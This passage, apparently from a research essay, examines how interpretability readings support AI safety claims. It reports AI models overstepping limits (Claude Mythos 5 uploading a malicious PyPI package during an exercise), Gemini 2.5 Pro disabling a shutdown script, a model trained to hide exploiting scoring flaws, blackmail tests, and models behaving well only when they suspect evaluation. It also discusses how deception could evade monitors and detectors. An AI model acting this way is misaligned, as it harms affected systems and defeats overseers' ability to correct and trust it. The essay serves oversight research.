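In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They could study this contribution through a single vector $w$, because a neuron always writes along the same one. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

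One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic to someone who reads only its inputs, but it has the same effect in both cases. It has this effect only when its activation is negative, so someone who read $w$ without checking the activation's sign would get the neuron's contribution backwards.

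One output does not always correspond to one concept, though. The evangelist and the password cracker share only a name. A neuron that makes the word "lie" more likely might do so both for a false statement and for the position of a golf ball, so it would be more accurate to say that it promotes the word than that it represents deception. The 1% figure also covers only unrelated concepts that a neuron contributes *at the same time*. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so the figure does not estimate how many neurons are polysemantic in the older sense.

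Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally stood for things related to the fact. Single neurons can thus be interpretable even when knowledge of a fact is spread across many of them, much as Hinton and colleagues proposed with their microfeatures.

### Larger models and harder texts

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

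Within each family of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token. The largest had 36 times as many neurons and needed 21.5% of them, or about 286,000 per token. The number needed rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite.

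Despite its title, the study doesn't show that the neurons are polysemantic. A larger model may use more kinds of information to predict a word, with a separate neuron for each. The permitted rise in loss was also a percentage, and larger models usually have a lower loss, so the standard was stricter for them in absolute terms. The study does show that labelling neurons is only a start. If 2% to 4% of the neurons that Gemma 3's largest model needs were as obscure as Cammarata's remainder, between 6,000 and 11,000 of them would be unexplained at every token.

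The study also qualifies the 92.2% figure. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but left a shared, always-active expert untouched. If the shared expert is counted, Goodfire kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. This is still sparse, and sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models.

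A further check tested whether the router, which decides which experts in a mixture-of-experts model process each token, could make expert neurons look selective. The neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, which was not checked and whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

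testingthewaters, who called for tests on jailbreaks and other unusual inputs, also proposes that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. This is a hard baseline for neuron descriptions to beat. A description may predict that a neuron will fire on a story about fraud, but anyone who reads the story already knows that it concerns fraud. The description adds something if it helps to predict what the model will do next or provides information that isn't in the text.

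### What the critics dispute

*Media Monitor* summarises reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall prospects for interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) goes further and presents Nanda as disputing the claim that most neurons are readable.

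Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now, because Tigges and colleagues have since followed the essay with ablations, simulations and circuit tracing. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Somebody could label every transistor in a microprocessor correctly and still not understand how Donkey Kong works. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

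By the tests in earlier sections, the claim that most neurons have one main job has good support for strong activations in the few models that Goodfire has examined closely. The evidence for use is better than usual because it includes interventions as well as similar-looking examples. The evidence is weaker for near misses and unusual text, and it does not show that a neuron responds to nothing else, which Tigges and colleagues do not claim. An independent count of jobs with fixed rules, blind judges and random directions for comparison would help most. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure.

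### Which unit to use

Even if the claim is right, neurons may not be the best unit for every concept. A network whose neurons each have a single function might still have no neuron for deception and represent it only through a combination of neurons. The practical way to choose a unit is to test the candidates on the same inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this for harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

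For deception, a researcher could compare the best neuron, the best learned feature from two or three dictionaries, and a classifier trained on labelled lies. The researcher should test them all on the same near misses, using one set of passages to choose among candidates and another for the final score. If the classifier scores highest, it is the best detector, though its direction may combine several things that the network handles separately. If a single neuron does nearly as well, it is easier to investigate, because its inputs and outputs are part of the model and will be the same for other researchers. The report should state how many candidates the researcher tried, since a neuron chosen in advance needs much less evidence than the best of 100,000.

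## Using a label in a safety argument

Comparing a neuron, a learned feature and a trained classifier on the same lies gives a researcher a detector and an estimate of its errors. A safety argument uses the detector's reading as evidence for a statement about the model, such as that it suspected it was being tested or that it was not deceiving anyone. Developers now publish such statements. A reading that is good enough to support one of them can be far too weak to support another.

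### How developers use internal readings

Anthropic examines learned features when it assesses a new Claude model. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to estimate which features mattered most to an output. The feature labels include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

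Readers easily infer too much from such labels. *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a blog post about the same model, reports that features associated with backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active while the model planned to exploit a permissions flaw. The post concludes that the model knew it was breaking the rules. But a plan for an exploit is about vulnerabilities, so the same features would probably fire on a security textbook too. A feature that fired on this plan but not on authorised security work would be much better evidence.

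OpenAI has used learned features to explain why a model's behaviour changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, and the model began to misbehave on unrelated questions too. They compared the features' activations before and after this training. One feature that had become more active also responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activation in the original model produced misbehaviour, and decreasing it in the retrained model reduced misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the feature helps control the misbehaviour, but it is not evidence for the word "persona", which is an interpretation of the text that activates the feature.

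In September 2026, Anthropic used internal readings to investigate four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that the internet was simulated. Anthropic had at first accepted that the model believed this, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

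Anthropic gives internal readings a modest role, although they might show what a model believed without relying on what it wrote. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, and says only that internal readings "weakly" suggest a mismatch with what the model wrote. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic lists "exploratory" interpretability work as one of several supports for the claim that a model could not undermine its alignment assessment. The others include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and tests of its ability to commit sabotage.

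Other people tend to drop these cautions when they repeat the findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* states as fact that the model "reasoned internally" about how to hide its actions from a grader. The evidence for this kind of reasoning came from machine-written descriptions of the model's activations.

### Natural language autoencoders

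*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool that writes these descriptions. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation vector into a short English description, then tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. The features of a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, still need labels.

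It has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which the activation vector $h$ takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* reads only $z$. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from, plus a final linear map that produces an estimate $\hat h$. Training minimises the average squared error

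$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the error is smaller. To report how well the pair does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a fifth to two fifths of the variation in the activations is missing from the descriptions.

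This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they acknowledge that this wording invites a certain kind of answer. Some of what reads like a report of thinking may therefore be a style that the verbalizer learned at this stage.

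A feature has one label for all inputs, but a verbalizer writes a new description for every vector. To count the descriptions that mention a given concept, such as being tested, researchers use a language model to grade each one yes or no. This grade is a single quantity read from the network, so it has a precision and a recall like any other unit.

The best support for the method comes from cases in which a description led researchers to a guess that could have been wrong but was confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated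 into English with a reply left in its original language, and then found such examples in the training data.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the effects of learned features supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

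The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affects the model's output. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model normally ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

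The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text does not mention. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers learned this from claims about the input, which they could check by reading it. The error rate could be quite different for claims about what the model suspects, which can't be checked that way.

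The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects that a verbalizer can hallucinate the thinking that a monitor is supposed to detect. A single learned feature is a simple calculation and can add much less information of its own.

### "The feature fired, so the model suspected a test"

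This inference needs high precision when models suspect tests as often as they do in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 by taking 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagging the transcript if the description of any token referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing.

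For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation on which the method flags 6% of transcripts is hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, which shows that the method can flag a transcript because testing is the topic, even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

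The rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If false mentions occurred independently, a 4% rate over 50 tokens would rise to about a third over 500 tokens. The real increase would probably be smaller, because false mentions cluster in conversations about testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the rule is arbitrary and that the measure is not calibrated, so a reading of 20% does not mean that the model represents the conversation as a possible test 20% of the time.

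The evidence better supports comparisons between conditions. The measure was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the changes were within the noise. These results support a claim such as "the model suspects a test more often on this evaluation than on that one". A claim about one transcript depends on the measure's precision, which falls when suspicion is rare, as it does for any rare concept.

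Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 covers a single transcript, in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), descriptions of the model's activations referred to something as real, although the surrounding text did not. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the description was of a real payment page that had loaded. The same count from an exercise that really was simulated would help interpret the 19%.

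The verbalizer's ability to draw its own conclusions matters a great deal here. When Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the incident one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the same model might reach the same judgement from traces of those outputs in the activations. Its description would then be correct about the payment page without showing what the model had concluded during the task.

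Anthropic also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in matched sentences. So we would expect about 70% of the high scores anyway. The rest may reflect doubt, but the comparison doesn't show which positions contain it.

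A third analysis looked for signs that the model was making excuses. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may just summarise the text.

For a second model, Anthropic found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right kind of control, but its value depends on how many answers it includes. If the signal appeared in about 5% of answers, a set of 15 would contain none about half the time, and finding none would be surprising only in a set of about 60 or more.

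Even a correct reading of Mythos 5's doubt would not explain what the model did. Anthropic edited the evidence at one point in the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then ran the model again. It wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

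### "The feature stayed silent, so there was no deception"

Silence is useful only if the unit would probably have fired on deception. Let $\pi$ be the probability of deception before the reading, $R$ the unit's recall and $F$ its rate of false alarms. After a silent reading, the probability of deception is

$$P(\text{deception}\mid\text{silent})=\frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R)+(1-\pi)(1-F)}$$

Suppose that the prior is 5%, false alarms are negligible, and recall was 80% on the lies used for testing. Silence then lowers the probability to

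$$\frac{0.05\times0.2}{0.05\times0.2+0.95}\approx1.0\%$$

If the model is deceiving in a new way, on which the unit's recall is only 30%, the same silence lowers it much less:

$$\frac{0.05\times0.7}{0.05\times0.7+0.95}\approx3.6\%$$

The reading is identical in both cases, and only a test on the new kind of deception could tell the developer which figure applies.

In practice, transcripts may contain a mixture of familiar and new kinds of deception. Imagine 10,000 transcripts, of which 250 contain familiar deception and another 250 contain a new kind. The unit misses 50 of the familiar cases and 175 of the new ones, so about 2.3% of the transcripts that it doesn't flag are deceptive. The new kind makes up half of all the deceptive transcripts but 78% of those the unit misses. If a developer clears every transcript that the unit doesn't flag, most of the deception that gets through will be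 of the kind the unit is bad at detecting.

Several inactive readings can be stronger evidence against deception than one. If a unit with 30% recall had ten independent chances to detect the same deception and stayed inactive each time, the probability of deception would fall from 5% to about 0.15%. But if the unit never responds to this kind of deception, repeated readings add no evidence. Readings from neighbouring tokens, or from many transcripts of the same kind, are unlikely to be independent.

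A unit needs a recall of about 98% for its inactivity to lower the probability of deception from a prior of 5% to 0.1%. Showing this recall with 95% confidence would take nearly 160 deceptive cases of the relevant kind without a miss. Nobody has 160 confirmed examples of the kind of deception that worries people most, in which a capable model pursues a hidden aim of its own.

Recall also depends on whether the unit covers every way the network could encode the concept. Feature absorption can leave gaps, and so can the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned those flaws. Descriptions from one trained on activations two thirds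 of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the flaws.

Their method also missed suspicion that the model had put into words. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The model wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the descriptions indicated. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a suspicious remark takes up 1% of a long response, 50 random tokens have only a 39% chance of including any of it. But descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not mention a test either, so describing more tokens would not have solved the whole problem. It would also take a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes.

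Some information may be impossible to put into words. A model with a hidden trigger, for instance, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that Claude can describe only a small set of its representations, while much more processing happens automatically. If verbalizers have the same limitation, the absence of a concept from their output is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

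### "We suppressed the feature and behaviour held"

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising the tests. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

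Now suppose the rate had stayed at 0%. To conclude that the good behaviour did not depend on suspicion, we would need evidence that the subtraction removed the suspicion and that the model had no other representation of being tested that it could use instead. We would also need enough runs, since seeing no misbehaviour in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

Data from Claude Opus 4.6 show why the first requirement matters. Anthropic steered the model away from evaluation awareness on nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness even without steering, either in writing or in the descriptions. If those measurements are right, there was almost nothing to suppress, so unchanged behaviour on those six would not be evidence about the effect of suspicion. On the other three, awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger, so unchanged behaviour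 would be better evidence of suspicion's effect.

A null result can also come from the wrong intervention. In the rhyming experiment, adding the difference between "rabbit" and "mouse" often changed the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but replacing the whole activation with the edited version did not. The same replacement consistently worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. Someone who tried only replacement in Opus 4.6 could have concluded that the plan had no effect.

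As a positive control, researchers could train a model to behave well only when it suspects a test, then check whether suppressing the feature brings out the bad behaviour. If it does, then finding that the same suppression leaves another model's behaviour unchanged is stronger evidence that its good behaviour doesn't depend on suspecting a test, though that model may encode suspicion differently.

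When suppression changes behaviour, researchers should check that the change is specific. Subtracting any large vector might make a model careless, so they should compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a small experiment with Opus 4.6, in which the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. When the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with random vectors, and it never stopped giving numbers. This is evidence that the steering acted specifically on the model's use of the information about reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

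### Whether it matters what the unit represents

Some researchers think that most of these questions matter little in practice. They think a reading needs to do a useful job better than the alternatives, whether or not it "represents" deception. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) explains why the Google DeepMind team moved towards this position. The team now judges methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal, and recommends trying simple methods first.

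One of its examples did not require examining the model's internals. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

The team's earlier results with learned features are the main evidence for this approach. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors to recognize harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on requests disguised with four kinds of jailbreak and tested them on two others. They also included harmless near misses, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. They expected learned features to do well on the new jailbreaks because a detector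 built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

An ordinary linear classifier on the model's activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the new cases. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fit it, but performed distinctly worse than the classifier on the new cases. Classifiers trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also lost 0.04 to 0.05 of AUC on the new cases, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

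Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for learned features kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline. Without comparing against such a baseline, a developer may credit the label "harmful intent" for results that any reasonable classifier would have achieved.

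Learned features helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue more generally that learned features may be a poor way to act on a concept already specified, but are good at revealing concepts that nobody thought to look for.

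Natural language autoencoders have passed a pragmatic test of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate the version of Haiku 3.5 that hid that it was exploiting scoring flaws. Agents that could read the autoencoders' descriptions found the root cause without access to the model's training data. Giving agents learned features did not reliably improve their success rate.

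The objection to the pragmatic view is that success on known cases does not establish success on new ones. The two held-out jailbreaks were new to the classifier, but the researchers had chosen them from known prompts, so an AUC of 0.999 on them does not show how the classifier will do on methods invented later. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly warns that a lie detector responding only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get an excellent score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception entirely.

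Evidence that a unit represents a concept could help predict how the unit will behave in new cases. If a model has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a unit that tracks the truth should be active whatever form the lie takes. This gives a reason to expect the unit to work on unfamiliar lies, which a benchmark score alone does not. But Smith and colleagues had a similar reason to expect learned features to generalise better, and they were wrong. Researchers therefore still need to test the prediction on new cases.

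The pragmatic view seems right for a monitor whose alarms people check, because they can count its false alarms and replace it when a better one appears. It is less convincing when a developer treats the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety, because nobody investigates the cases that the monitor misses.

### Standards for different claims

The table below lists the tests a reading should pass before each use. It combines the tests from earlier sections and is not a published standard.

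| Use of the reading | Example | Tests it should have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for investigation | "Check how the model treats the grader" | The label fits the examples, or a theme recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens |
| Claim about information | "These activations carry information about being tested" | Held-out inputs, near misses, matched controls and agreement with a second method |
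| Alarm | "Send this transcript to a reviewer" | Precision and recall at a fixed threshold on realistic traffic, and better results than a trained classifier or a model that reads the transcript |
| Explanation | "It behaved well because it suspected a test" | The tests for a claim about information, plus an intervention that changes this behaviour more than matched controls do and leaves other behaviour alone |
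| Reassurance from silence | "Nothing fired, so it was not deceiving anyone" | High recall on planted cases of kinds that the detector's designers had not seen, at several layers, including cases built to evade it |
| Grounds for deployment | "The readings show that this model is safe to release" | All the tests above on the model that will be released, again after any further training, plus evidence that does not share the readings' blind spots |

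A label needs stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A developer can follow many weak leads, because a bad one wastes only an afternoon. But a developer who wrongly takes an inactive "deception" unit as a sign that a model is safe may release a deceptive model. If the developer also claims that the model represents the concept as a single unit, a learned feature should reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

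Published criteria cover parts of this scale. Lamsiyah and colleagues' weak and moderate ratings for labels correspond roughly to the first two rows. Pohl and colleagues' four dimensions cover claims about information and use, but not how often an alarm will be right in a particular setting. The pragmatic criterion, that a method should beat strong baselines on a relevant task, belongs mainly in the third row.

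Anthropic treats agreement between the template lens and the verbalizer as meaningful evidence that the activations encode a concept. The second row is somewhat stricter because both tools read the same activations and could agree just by picking up the topic of the text. Matched controls can reveal when this happens, and Anthropic used them for some of its results.

By these standards, the measure of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 supports a claim about information, at least for comparisons between conditions. The readings from Mythos 5 are worth following up, but they would need more controls to support a stronger claim. The linear classifier for harmful requests is close to usable as an alarm for the jailbreaks its designers knew about, but someone still has to measure its precision on real traffic.

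Tests with planted cases, which the fifth row requires, have begun. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a January 2026 test of whether the company's pre-release audits could catch models it had trained to sabotage it overtly. A model that conceals its sabotage would be a harder and more relevant case. To measure the recall of an internal reading, such a test must also record whether the reading itself detected the sabotage, because an audit can succeed through ordinary conversation with the model.

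Internal readings may be unable to support the last row. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, developers will have to base release decisions mostly on other evidence and on safeguards that work whatever a model believes. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.
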